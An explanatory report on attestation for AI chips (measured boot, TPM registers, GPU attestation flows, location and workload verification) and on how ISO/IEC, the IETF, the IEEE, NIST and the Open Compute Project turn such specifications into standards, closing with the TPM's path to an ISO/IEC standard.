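# How specifications for verifying AI hardware become standards

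## What it takes for a computer to prove what it is and what it runs

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its own identity and state, which another party can check. Cloud customers use it to check whether a rented server contains genuine chips and runs the software they expect. Researchers in AI governance see it as a possible basis for checking compliance with rules on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. A signed statement is useful only if the recipient can interpret it, so attestation depends on specifications, documents that define what a product must do. A specification becomes a standard when a recognised body approves it. The main bodies in this field are ISO/IEC (two international standards organisations that publish jointly), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the engineers' association IEEE, the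 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware.

The usual names for the participants come from the IETF. The attester is the device that produces evidence, which is a report about itself. The verifier judges the evidence and issues an attestation result, and the relying party acts on that result.

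An operating system's report on itself is poor evidence because firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, runs earlier and can give it false information. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST report (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of LoJax, malware that became known in August 2018. LoJax was in the firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and went undetected by standard virus scans. Attestation therefore has to begin below any software an attacker might have changed.

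### Hashes, keys and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, and in practice any change to the file gives a different number. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a value beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message.

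In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware, a program or a configuration file. The root of trust is the small part of a device that takes the first measurement. Nothing earlier exists to check it, so others must trust it without further proof, and the device's other claims rest on it. Manufacturers often put the root in read-only memory. As Bartock and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to attack but also impossible to patch if it has a flaw, which is a good reason to keep it small.

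The machine then starts in stages. Under measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and stores the hash where later software cannot rewrite it, often in a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that also holds keys. Software can only extend this register, using the rule R′ = H(R ‖ m). The chip joins the old value R to the new measurement m, hashes the pair, and keeps the result. The final value depends on every component and the order in which they ran. Malicious firmware cannot erase its own trace, because the previous stage recorded its hash before it ran.

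Secure boot uses a similar chain, but each stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the signature is valid. Measured boot lets the component run and leaves an outside party to judge it. Many machines use both.

To send measurements to an outsider, the device needs a key that nobody else has. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that never leaves it, and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. The key that signed this certificate may have its own certificate, and so on up to the manufacturer's root key, which the verifier already knows. The manufacturer can also revoke a certificate, for instance if keys are stolen. Finally, the verifier needs a reference value, the known good measurement to compare the evidence against, because it can't interpret a measurement on its own.

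All this concerns how a machine started. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner or operator cannot read or alter, protects what happens afterwards. Running work inside a TEE to protect data while it is in use is called confidential computing. The isolation is not perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites several attacks on SGX, an older Intel design, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. If the same isolation protects the signing key, a successful attack puts both the data and the evidence in doubt.

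### A rented AI server proves its state

Suppose a company, the relying party, wants to run its own model on a rented server with one Intel processor and eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. It has uploaded the encrypted model and left the decryption key with a key broker, a program outside the server that releases secrets only if certain conditions are met. Intel (2026) documents an arrangement for this case in which Intel and NVIDIA both act as verifiers. The processor has to take part because a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own. A protected virtual machine on the processor sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU and controls what passes through it.

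1. Client software in the virtual machine obtains a nonce, a fresh random number, from Intel's verification service. The nonce stops the operator from replaying a report from a day when the machine was clean.

2. The client collects measurements. The processor supplies a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. Each GPU supplies hashes of its firmware and of the parts of the driver that run on the GPU itself.

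3. The devices put the nonce and the measurements into reports and sign them. With each GPU's report comes a chain of certificates, five of them according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, leading up to NVIDIA's root key.

4. Intel's service verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the rest to NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks there one by one. The nonce in the report must match the one sent, the certificates must be valid and unrevoked, and the signature must fit. The service then fetches signed lists of reference values for the driver and firmware versions in question, checks the signatures on those too, and compares the values with the measurements.

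5. NVIDIA's service returns a signed result. Intel's service checks the signature and places the result inside its own signed token, which uses an IETF format. In the sample that Intel prints, the GPUs have secure boot on and debugging disabled, run driver 590.48.01, and show "success" for the comparison of measurements. One further value, true or false, sums up the whole group.

6. The company's key broker checks the token and applies the company's policy. That policy may be stricter than the verifier's, for example by refusing an old driver that is still genuine. If everything passes, the broker releases the key and the virtual machine decrypts the model.

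An operator might pass along a valid result and then intercept the key released in step 6. Bartock and colleagues describe the usual remedy. The TEE generates a key pair inside itself and includes the public key, or its hash, in the signed evidence. The relying party uses that public key to encrypt the key it releases, so only this TEE can decrypt it.

If an attacker changes one byte of the firmware on one of the eight GPUs, secure boot should catch it first, because the manufacturer's signature no longer matches the file and the GPU will not load it. If the attacker has bypassed secure boot, the server starts and the nonce goes into the report as before. The signature on the report can still be valid because the device key is genuine, but the comparison in step 4 fails. The hash of the altered firmware does not match the reference value, so the entry for that GPU changes from "success" to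 "fail". The value for the whole group then becomes false, even though the other seven GPUs pass, and the broker does not release the key. If the changed byte is in code that the device's certificate also identifies, a separate check that the certificate and report agree may fail too.

Altered firmware cannot hide the change by reporting the old hash, since code that ran earlier took the measurement. The operator cannot change the hash afterwards either, because any edit to the report invalidates the signature. A stolen device key is more dangerous because the thief can sign any report until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

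A mismatch can have causes other than an attack. NVIDIA gives two, a GPU in developer mode and an unsupported version of the driver or firmware. If the mismatch persists with supported versions in production mode, NVIDIA advises users to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes.

### What parties who do not know each other must agree on

The company in the example could rely on services that two manufacturers had already made to work together. Parties without such services must agree on five things themselves or find a standard that specifies them.

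- The format of the messages. Small differences are enough to break an automatic check. Version 1.0 of NVIDIA's remote results gives a good comparison as "comparison-successful" and version 3.0 gives it as "success", so a rule that looks for one string will reject the other. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a stranger case. The company's BlueField-3 networking processor follows a draft specification, and as a result it puts its firmware hashes in a certificate field that the official registry reserves for something else.

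- The method of measurement, which means the hash function, the exact bytes it covers and the order of the steps. BlueField-3 makes one SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration together with the first piece of changeable firmware, and another of the firmware that runs afterwards. A verifier that drew the line elsewhere would expect different numbers from a healthy device.

- The source of reference values. Someone must publish them for each version, sign them and keep them current. NVIDIA hosts its own, outside the customer's systems, so that an intruder there cannot swap them. Customers remain dependent on the manufacturer even when they avoid its verifier: the local verifier that Intel offers as an option still gets both the reference values and the revocation status from NVIDIA.

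- Trust in the manufacturer's key. For its networking products NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and supplies the values by which others judge them. A commercial customer may accept that. A government that suspects the manufacturer, or the state where it is based, learns little from a valid signature.

- Testing. A badly built device can sign well-formed reports about the wrong firmware, and the signature will not reveal it. Conformance testing, checking that a product does what a specification requires, has to come from somewhere. TPMs have a partial answer in FIPS 140, the US government's validation scheme for cryptographic modules, but that scheme examines the module and not whether the server around it sends the right measurements.

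### Four claims of rising difficulty

The easiest claim to attest is that a chip is genuine, and products now do this on a large scale. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from NVIDIA, checks GPUs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as optional software. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, and said it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That total is for monitored GPUs, not attested ones, because the service also monitors the older Hopper generation but can attest only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

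Existing products can also attest, within limits, that a chip runs particular software. In April 2026, Ansari rated the attestation of AI workloads for governance as still needing research and development, partly because confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support several GPUs at once. That reason is now partly out of date, since Intel's June 2026 documentation covers up to eight GPUs in one request. But frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and neither source reports one attestation covering a machine of that size. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that the confidential computing Google and NVIDIA offer to people who rent machines does not extend to the APIs through which four AI vendors sell access to their models. A person who sends a question to such a model therefore gets no proof of which model answered. According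 to the survey, vendors could comply with a requirement for such proof within two or three years by adapting existing technology. Even a successful attestation shows only that the expected code was loaded, not that the code is safe or free of exploitable bugs.

Location is harder to prove because nothing in a key or a hash depends on where the chip is. A server can carry a location tag, and Bartock and colleagues describe how to store the tag's hash in a TPM and include it in the evidence. But the signature shows only that nobody has changed the tag since someone wrote it. A better method is to send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip within ct/2 of the sender, where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond, for example, came from at most 150 kilometres away. Delays can make the chip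 seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless the key has left the chip.

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, about a comparison of five types of location check. Only this timing method and physical inspection met the researchers' four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning and video inspection were among those that fell short on security. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure for accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which may be enough to identify the country but not the building. It also reports that NVIDIA has set no date for its new requirement. Location checks are moving from research into use, but for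 now they can give a coarse estimate at best.

The hardest claim to prove is that a machine did only the work its operator declared, and ways of proving it are still being researched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates stating that a given text came from a given model on given inputs, or that a model came from given code and data. It reports that a limited version already exists as open-source software. But a certificate for the morning's work doesn't show what the machine did in the afternoon, and a second cluster that the operator never declared produces no certificates at all, which the paper treats as a gap its certificates cannot close. Meters built into the chip could cover the afternoon's work by counting every operation, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take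 another four years before enough chips had them.

Some researchers have tried to verify a chip's work without relying on the chip itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU sat idle, trained models or ran inference (using a model that has already been trained). A detector built only from recordings of idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five different ways. This is a strong result for a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. However, the detector only distinguishes types of work, so it could confirm that nobody trained a model but not that the GPU ran a specific job. It also needs a complete and uncorrupted recording of the permitted work. When idling was left out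 of that recording, the detector raised false alarms during 99.97% of idle time. That error would be easy to notice, but a corrupt recording can undermine the check.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that the GPU itself may be untrustworthy. Its experiments give the GPU tasks that are heavy on sequential steps, memory or matrix multiplication, and check speed, power and memory use for signs of other work running at the same time. The paper says these measurements might reveal how busy a GPU is, and states explicitly that they are not an enforcement protocol.

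Checking such claims matters to AI governance because its rules currently rest on what companies report. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, yet Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to confirm a developer's figure. Export controls have a similar weakness. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Hardware is an attractive place to check because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues, large-scale AI cannot do without it, it is physical and countable, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Evidence from the hardware might also let a developer show compliance without handing over its model, which would matter most between rival states.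 Whether that evidence can be made strong enough for rivals is in dispute. Estimates from experts the board consulted ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Governments also need precise standards, which better chips would not supply. Aarne (2025) says in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk on extending today's patchwork of attestation to whole data centres, that governments cannot mandate such checks, or make agreements about them, without standards that specify what they are talking about.

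## How a draft becomes a standard in ISO/IEC, the IETF, the IEEE, NIST and the Open Compute Project

The five bodies differ most in who decides. Countries vote at ISO and IEC. At the IETF, the chairs of a working group judge whether the group has dealt with the objections to a text. Individuals or companies vote at the IEEE. NIST makes its own decision after considering public comments, and at the Open Compute Project a committee of people from member companies decides. Only NIST issues documents that are binding by themselves, and those bind only US federal agencies.

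### ISO/IEC: votes by country

Countries belong to ISO and IEC through national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in the United Kingdom. Most of their computing standards come from JTC 1, a joint committee in which each country has one vote. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October 2026. Under that rulebook, Part 1 of the directives by ISO/IEC (2026), participating members of a committee must vote, while observers may attend and comment. A national body that is neither can still vote on the late drafts.

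A company with an idea for an attestation standard has to persuade someone else to propose it. Those with the right to propose include national bodies, the committee's own secretariat, other committees and certain liaison organisations. The proposal then goes through these stages.

1. Proposal. Participating members have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the committee's chair shortens the ballot. Two thirds of those voting must agree. At least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts to do the work, or four in a committee with 16 or fewer participating members.

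2. Working draft. The experts write the text in a working group. National bodies appoint most of them, but they act in a personal capacity.

3. Committee draft. National bodies comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the chair judges whether there is consensus. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, but the directives add that sustained opposition is not a veto. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

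4. Enquiry draft. All national bodies may vote, over 12 weeks.

5. Final draft. A second vote lasts six weeks, and nobody may make technical changes afterwards. A draft that passed the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips this stage.

6. Publication, within six weeks.

The ballots and the shortest comment period add up to 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), not counting drafting. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, although a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. An idea can also spend up to 24 months as a preliminary item before the proposal. If a project uses all the time allowed, it can take six years to reach its last vote, whereas NVIDIA took about four years to advance two generations, from Hopper to Vera Rubin.

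A draft passes the enquiry vote, and later the final vote, if at least two thirds of the votes by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those of other national bodies, are against. Suppose 36 participating members vote, 25 for the draft and 11 against, and four other national bodies vote for it. Support among participating members is 25/36, or 69%, which is enough. But 11 of all 40 votes, or 27.5%, are against, so the draft fails.

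If only participating members vote, the limit of a quarter is the stricter condition, and a draft needs 75% support instead of 67%. Favourable votes from outside the committee make that limit easier to meet. In the example, the draft would have passed with eight of them, since 11/44 is exactly a quarter. A vote against counts only if technical comments come with it. If two of the 11 opponents had sent none, the share against would have been 9/38, or 23.7%, and the draft would have passed. No single country can therefore block a standard for verifying chips, but a group with just over a quarter of the votes can if each member supplies technical objections.

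If an enquiry draft fails, the chair can send a revised version to a new vote of eight weeks, return it to the committee for comments, or put it forward as a Technical Specification, a lesser type of document for subjects still in development. The committee can also cancel the project.

### Faster routes for texts written elsewhere

A consortium that has already written a specification can ask ISO/IEC to adopt it. JTC 1 long had a special route for this, the transposition of "publicly available specifications" (PAS). The industry consortium that wrote the Trusted Platform Module specification used this route. In 1999, JTC 1's nominal target for the process was eleven months. ToIP's *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, written for a Linux Foundation project on digital trust, describes a 12-week ballot followed by eight weeks for translation.

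Since October 2026 a single adoption process has replaced both this route and a similar one called fast-track. A committee's secretariat, a participating member or a liaison organisation can propose a text from any source if the organisation that published it consents. The publisher can also apply to become a "recognized submitter", which requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week ballot. The status lasts two years and can be extended by five years at a time. In both cases the committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to start, and the text then goes straight to the 12-week enquiry vote under the two conditions above. The three ballots take a new submitter 24 weeks in total.

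Under this faster procedure, countries that had no part in writing the text can do little more than accept or reject it. If comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, unless the submitter agreed at the start that the text could move to the normal procedure. A consortium whose members already sell products built to the text has good reason to prefer this procedure.

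Whichever route a text takes, the holder of a patent on a technique it requires must offer to negotiate licences worldwide on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a fee. Without that offer, the committee can include the technique only if the governing boards of ISO or IEC authorise it. ISO and IEC own the copyright in what they publish and sell most standards, commonly for between about 50 and 250 Swiss francs. A consortium keeps the copyright in its original version, so it can keep giving that version away. National bodies may republish an international standard as their own, but its approval does not oblige them to do so or require manufacturers to comply.

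### The IETF: rough consensus

The IETF has no members, and its working groups do not decide by vote. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and has no standing by itself. A company can therefore post a draft the day it finishes writing it and truthfully say that it has filed one with the IETF. The important step is adoption by a working group. The chairs ask on a public mailing list whether the group wants to use the text as a basis for its own work, and they decide based on the replies. After adoption, the group controls the content. The original authors often stay on as editors, but they have to write what the group agrees on.

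The chairs look for rough consensus. RFC 7282, a 2014 explanation by Pete Resnick, describes this as a state in which the group has addressed every objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. The number of people on each side matters little. A hundred people in favour may not amount to rough consensus if five have pointed out a serious flaw and nobody has answered them. Five engineers who have worked through the problem can also prevail over a hundred newcomers who oppose them without giving a technical reason. At meetings, chairs have traditionally asked people to hum for or against an option to gauge support without counting votes.

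Once the group considers the text ready, the chairs issue a working group last call, often for two weeks. An area director, one of the engineers who oversee the IETF's subject areas, reviews the document, and then a last call of at least two weeks goes to the whole IETF. The area directors then consider the document as the Internet Engineering Steering Group. For a standard, at least one of them must vote yes, two thirds must vote yes or have no objection, and none may maintain a "discuss", a position that blocks the document until the area director who raised it withdraws it. The text is then published as an RFC, a numbered document that never changes.

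Not every RFC is a standard. Some are informational or experimental, and an independent editor can publish RFCs without IETF consensus. Standards-track RFCs begin as Proposed Standards, and many widely used protocols never go further. The process commonly takes two years or more from the first draft. The IETF has no fixed limit like ISO/IEC's 36 months, so authors can keep a draft active indefinitely by posting a new version before the old one expires.

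IETF participants must disclose patents that they know to cover their own contributions. The IETF does not require the patent holder to grant a licence, but a working group may choose a different technique if the licence terms look bad. RFCs are free to read, and following them is voluntary.

### The IEEE: a project and a ballot

At the IEEE, a standard begins with a project authorisation request, which states the scope and purpose of the proposed text. A standards committee, usually part of an IEEE technical society, sponsors the request, and the Standards Board of the IEEE Standards Association approves it. The authorisation lasts four years unless the board extends it. A working group then writes the draft. In some groups each individual has a vote, while in others each company or institution has one.

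The sponsor next forms a ballot group, which may include people who had no part in the drafting. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, fewer than 30% of those may abstain, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes must be yes. The 25 to 11 split in the ISO/IEC example would fall short of that approval threshold. Voters who reject a draft have to explain what would change their minds. The working group responds to the comments, and the ballot group votes again on the changes, several times if necessary. Finally, the Standards Board checks that everyone followed the procedure and approves the standard.

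IEEE 2952, a standard for secure computing based on trusted execution environments, went through this process and was approved in 2023. It describes a framework and sets general requirements in areas such as isolation, confidentiality and performance, giving buyers and suppliers a shared description of what a system should provide. It does not specify the exact format of the evidence that a particular chip produces, which a verifier also needs to know. The standard is voluntary, and approving it did not involve testing any product.

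If a standard may require the use of a patent, the IEEE asks the patent holder for a letter of assurance. In it, the holder can promise not to enforce the patent, offer licences free or at a reasonable rate, or decline to commit. The IEEE sells most of its standards, typically for tens to a few hundred dollars each, and gives some away.

### NIST: guidance and mandatory standards

NIST is a government agency, and its staff decide what to write, sometimes because a law or presidential order requires it. They publish a draft, take comments from anyone, often for one to three months, and then publish either a second draft or the final text. There is no vote, and NIST can legally proceed however many people object, though it often explains how it dealt with the main comments.

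Most of the resulting NIST documents are guidance. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, by Bartock and colleagues, belongs to a series of reports that are not binding on anyone. The Special Publications in the 800 series are also guidance, but the White House budget office has long told federal agencies to apply them, with some latitude about how. Companies follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

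The Secretary of Commerce approves Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which are mandatory for federal agencies except in national security systems. For example, FIPS 204, which matters for attestation, specifies a digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST asked cryptographers for candidate methods in 2016, published the draft standard in August 2023 and published the final version in August 2024. The whole effort took about eight years, of which the formal procedure took one.

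NIST's publications are free to read. In its drafts, NIST usually asks readers to report relevant patents, and it may seek an assurance from the patent holders that they will license them free of charge or on reasonable terms.

### The Open Compute Project: specifications from member companies

The Open Compute Project organises its work into projects, such as servers, storage and security. Its *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024) gives each project up to four phases. In ideation, participants define a problem. In incubation, they recruit contributors and leaders, and they have 12 months to reach the next phase unless the steering committee extends the deadline. A project in the impact phase has an approved charter and contributions from at least two corporate members. A project enters termination when its work dwindles or becomes obsolete. The phases apply to the project, not its documents,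 so a specification from a project in the impact phase still needs its own approval.

The Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute* sets out how a specification is approved. A contributor sends an abstract to the project's leaders, signs a licence agreement, writes the specification on a standard template and presents it to the project. After addressing the feedback, the contributor presents the specification to the steering committee, which meets monthly. A majority of the committee's representatives must vote in favour. The text goes into a public database after a 30-day opt-out period, which the contributor can waive. The rules set no overall deadline, and they allow a well-prepared text to pass within months.

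The committee has three co-chairs, chosen by the foundation that runs the Open Compute Project, and one elected representative for each top-level project. It votes on several levels of specification. A base specification sets the general requirements and interfaces, and a design specification adds detail for a particular role. A product specification is precise enough for different manufacturers to build functionally identical equipment. The process is closely tied to commercial products. Earlier rules, since replaced (Open Compute Project, 2023), required contributors to show that a product would be available within 120 days.

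Contributors to the Open Compute Project keep their patents and copyright, but every licence the project uses lets others use and modify the contribution without a fee. This is a stronger guarantee than ISO/IEC's reasonable licensing terms, and a small manufacturer does not have to negotiate for it. The texts are free, and no member has to build or buy what the committee approves.

### The procedures side by side

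| | ISO/IEC | IETF | IEEE | NIST | Open Compute Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | National bodies, committees, some liaison organisations | Anyone | A sponsoring standards committee | NIST itself, sometimes on government orders | Member companies and individual members |
| Who decides | National bodies | Working group chairs, then the steering group | Ballot group, then the Standards Board | NIST; the Secretary of Commerce for FIPS | Steering committee |
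| Stages | Proposal, working draft, committee draft, enquiry draft, final draft, publication | Individual draft, adoption, last calls, steering group review, RFC | Project authorisation, draft, ballot, board approval | Public draft, comments, final text | Abstract, draft, project review, committee vote, publication |
| Threshold | Two thirds of participating members' votes in favour; at most a quarter of all votes against | Rough consensus; no blocking position in the steering group | 75% of ballots returned, 75% of votes in favour | No vote | Majority of the committee's representatives |
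| Duration | Up to 36 months to the final-draft stage, or 48 with an extension; less for adopted texts | Commonly two years or more | Up to four years, with extensions | About a year from draft to final for FIPS 204 | No set limit; months are possible |
| Patents | Licences on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee | Disclosure only | Letter of assurance, which may decline to commit | Assurance on request | Free licence from contributors |
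| Price of the text | Usually sold | Free | Usually sold | Free | Free |
| Duty to comply | None | None | None | FIPS bind federal agencies; other texts are guidance | None |

### How an approved text gains force

Buyers can require a standard in their purchasing terms, so that a supplier who does not follow it loses the sale. This works best where a few buyers account for much of the market, as in data-centre hardware. The Open Compute Project's undated profile page *Dharmesh Jani* lists steering committee members from Meta, Google and Microsoft, all very large buyers of servers. The others come from chip makers and designers, including Intel, AMD, Arm, NVIDIA and Samsung. A specification that suits these companies can spread through contracts without any government mentioning it, but one that serves only an outside inspector has no such buyers to require it.

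Certification schemes add a check on the product. A scheme defines the tests, decides who may carry them out and issues a certificate or mark. The Open Compute Project runs its own scheme, in which the "OCP Inspired" mark requires full compliance with an approved specification and "OCP Accepted" also requires the manufacturer to contribute the design files. ISO and IEC leave certification to others, and their rules require standards to stay neutral about who does the checking. Somebody else would therefore have to set up a scheme before a customer could ask for a device certified to an ISO/IEC attestation standard.

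Citation in law is the most powerful route and usually the slowest. A law can make a standard compulsory or, like the EU's AI Act, make following it one accepted way to comply. Under the Act, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Harmonised standards are written by a European standards body at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Providers can use other methods, but they then have to show that those methods are good enough. International standards have a further advantage because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist.

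Charging for a standard becomes a problem once a law relies on it, because people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose several harmonised standards that two non-profit organisations had requested.

FIPS 140, the US validation scheme that covers TPMs, combines all three routes. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its main requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Accredited laboratories test modules against these requirements, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificates. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so manufacturers must have their modules tested to sell to them for this purpose. ISO/IEC 19790 was voluntary when ISO and IEC approved it, but it became compulsory for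 this market because a government cited it, funded a validation scheme and bought validated modules.

### Who can afford to take part

Of these bodies, the Open Compute Project most openly ties influence to money. Its current fees date from January 2024, according to its *OCP Announces New Membership Model, Launching in 2024*. Its *Membership Levels & Overview* lists community membership at $5,000, with no vote in steering committee elections. Silver members pay $25,000 and have one vote, gold members pay $40,000 and have two, and platinum members pay $50,000 and have three. A single member can hold at most 15% of each type of leadership post at the silver level, 20% at gold and 25% at platinum. Under the 2023 rules, non-members could join project calls but could not contribute a specification.

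Elsewhere the fees are lower or absent, and the main demand is on participants' time. An engineer who spends one day a week on a standard for three years does about seven months of full-time work, not counting travel. A chip maker can treat that work as part of developing a product, while a charity has to find a donor to fund it. Sending comments to NIST and joining an IETF mailing list are both free. The IETF charges for its meetings but waives the fee for remote participants who cannot pay. At ISO/IEC the cost depends on the country, because each national body sets its own terms. In the United States, organisations pay for membership of INCITS, the committee that prepares the American position for JTC 1.

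Membership rules are a further obstacle for civil society groups at ISO/IEC. Organisations outside the national bodies can apply for liaison status, which gives them access to the discussions but no vote. To liaise with a committee, an organisation must be a non-profit legal entity with members, and must accept members from around the world or a broad region. The rules for liaising with a single working group are lighter, but the organisation is still expected to be multinational and have members. Many research institutes, including those that work on AI safety, have staff but no members. Their researchers can ask a national body to appoint them as experts, or a working group's convenor can invite them as guests, but a guest may attend only two meetings.

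The EU's 2012 standardisation regulation addressed this imbalance by providing public money for organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standards work. None of those categories obviously covers people who want to verify limits on AI training. The cheapest ways for them to take part are to submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF or a comment to NIST, but neither body has to adopt what they propose.

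## The Trusted Platform Module: from an industry consortium to an ISO/IEC standard

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) began as an industry specification, became an international standard, and is now in almost every new PC. PC makers include it as a separate security chip, as part of a larger chip, or as firmware running in a processor's trusted execution environment. Cloud companies also offer virtual versions to customers who rent machines.

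The module records and signs the measurements it receives, but it does not inspect the machine or stop any program from running. It can also seal a secret, which means encrypting the secret so that the module will decrypt it only while the module's registers hold chosen values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, uses sealing to keep the disk locked if someone has changed the start-up software.

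### How the registers work

A PC's module normally has 24 measurement registers, most of which start at zero when the machine powers on. Software can change them only through the measured boot rule, R′ = H(R ‖ m).

To illustrate the rule with small numbers, suppose H joins the digits of the old value R and the new measurement m, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. The measurement of the firmware is 12, and the measurement of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system, is 34.

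1. The firmware goes in first. Joining 00 and 12 gives 12, and the remainder is 12.

2. The boot loader follows. Joining 12 and 34 gives 1234, and the remainder is 70.

If the boot loader had gone in first, the register would have held 34 and then 17, computed from 3412. The order matters because each step takes the previous result as its input. In general, H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) differs from H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ a).

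Suppose an attacker has written malicious firmware and wants the register to read 34, as if only the boot loader had run. No command subtracts an entry, so the attacker has to find a further measurement that turns 70 into 34. This is easy with the toy hash, where 18 works because 7018 leaves a remainder of 34. For SHA-256 nobody knows a shortcut, so the attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number.

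A verifier cannot work out the list of components from the final value, so the computer also keeps a log of the measurements in ordinary memory. The verifier recalculates the value from the log and compares it with the signed register. If someone deletes the firmware's entry from the log, the calculation gives 34 while the register still holds 70.

Restarting the machine clears the registers, which has been a weak point. In 2018, researchers reported a flaw in the TPM 2.0 specification that let an attacker interrupt the power supply to reset the registers, then fill them with the measurements of a clean machine. The flaw was in how the module tracked the computer's state, not in the hash function. Manufacturers had to fix it with firmware updates for each type of hardware.

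### From an alliance to two ISO/IEC editions

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999, and more than 70 companies had joined within about a month. The Trusted Computing Group replaced it in 2003, and the first modules went into use that year. Laptops with built-in modules followed in 2006.

The group then submitted version 1.2 of its specification to ISO/IEC through the route for publicly available specifications. ISO/IEC published it in May 2009 as ISO/IEC 11889, and the Trusted Computing Group (2009) announced the result that August. The industry had been selling modules for about six years before there was an international standard for them.

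The group released TPM 2.0, a new design incompatible with version 1.2, in April 2014 and submitted it by the same route that year. ISO/IEC approved it by June 2015 and published it that December, about 20 months after its release.

The Trusted Computing Group has since kept revising its specification and had reached version 184 by March 2025, but ISO/IEC reconfirmed its 2015 text unchanged in 2021. Until the third edition appears, a buyer who cites the international standard is therefore citing the 2015 text. ISO/IEC (2026) opened a 12-week national ballot on part 2 of the new edition on 22 September 2026, so voting should close in mid-December.

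### China's own module and its vote

China had a competing design before the first edition appeared. US Embassy Beijing (2008) reported in a diplomatic cable that China had issued specifications in December 2007 for a Trusted Computing Module, which it described as a domestic equivalent of the TPM. The embassy saw the module as part of an effort to promote Chinese standards and reduce reliance on foreign technology. In March 2008, for example, nine Chinese ministries and agencies limited government purchases of encryption products for national security uses to an approved list. The cable is a trading rival's interpretation of Chinese policy, though it cites specific rules.

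China had also recently lost a vote at ISO. In 2006, according to InformationWeek, 22% of members supported WAPI, China's design for securing wireless networks, and 86% supported a rival IEEE design. Voters were concerned about a lack of openness in WAPI's security protocols.

China's 2009 vote on the TPM is unconfirmed. The foreword to the standard (ISO/IEC, 2009) gives the approval threshold at the time, at least 75% of the national bodies voting, but does not list votes by country.

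The Trusted Computing Group named 23 countries that approved TPM 2.0 in the final ballot in 2015, including China, Russia and the United States. Germany is not on the list, so it may have voted against or abstained.

The most likely reason for China's support is that TPM 2.0 allowed Chinese cryptography. Version 1.2 required the hash function SHA-1 and the American signature method RSA. TPM 2.0 gives each algorithm an identifying number and lets manufacturers choose which ones to include. The catalogue entry for part 2 of the 2015 edition, ISO (2015), lists Chinese government standards among its references, including those for the signature method SM2, the hash function SM3 and the cipher SM4. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore follow the international standard without relying on American algorithms.

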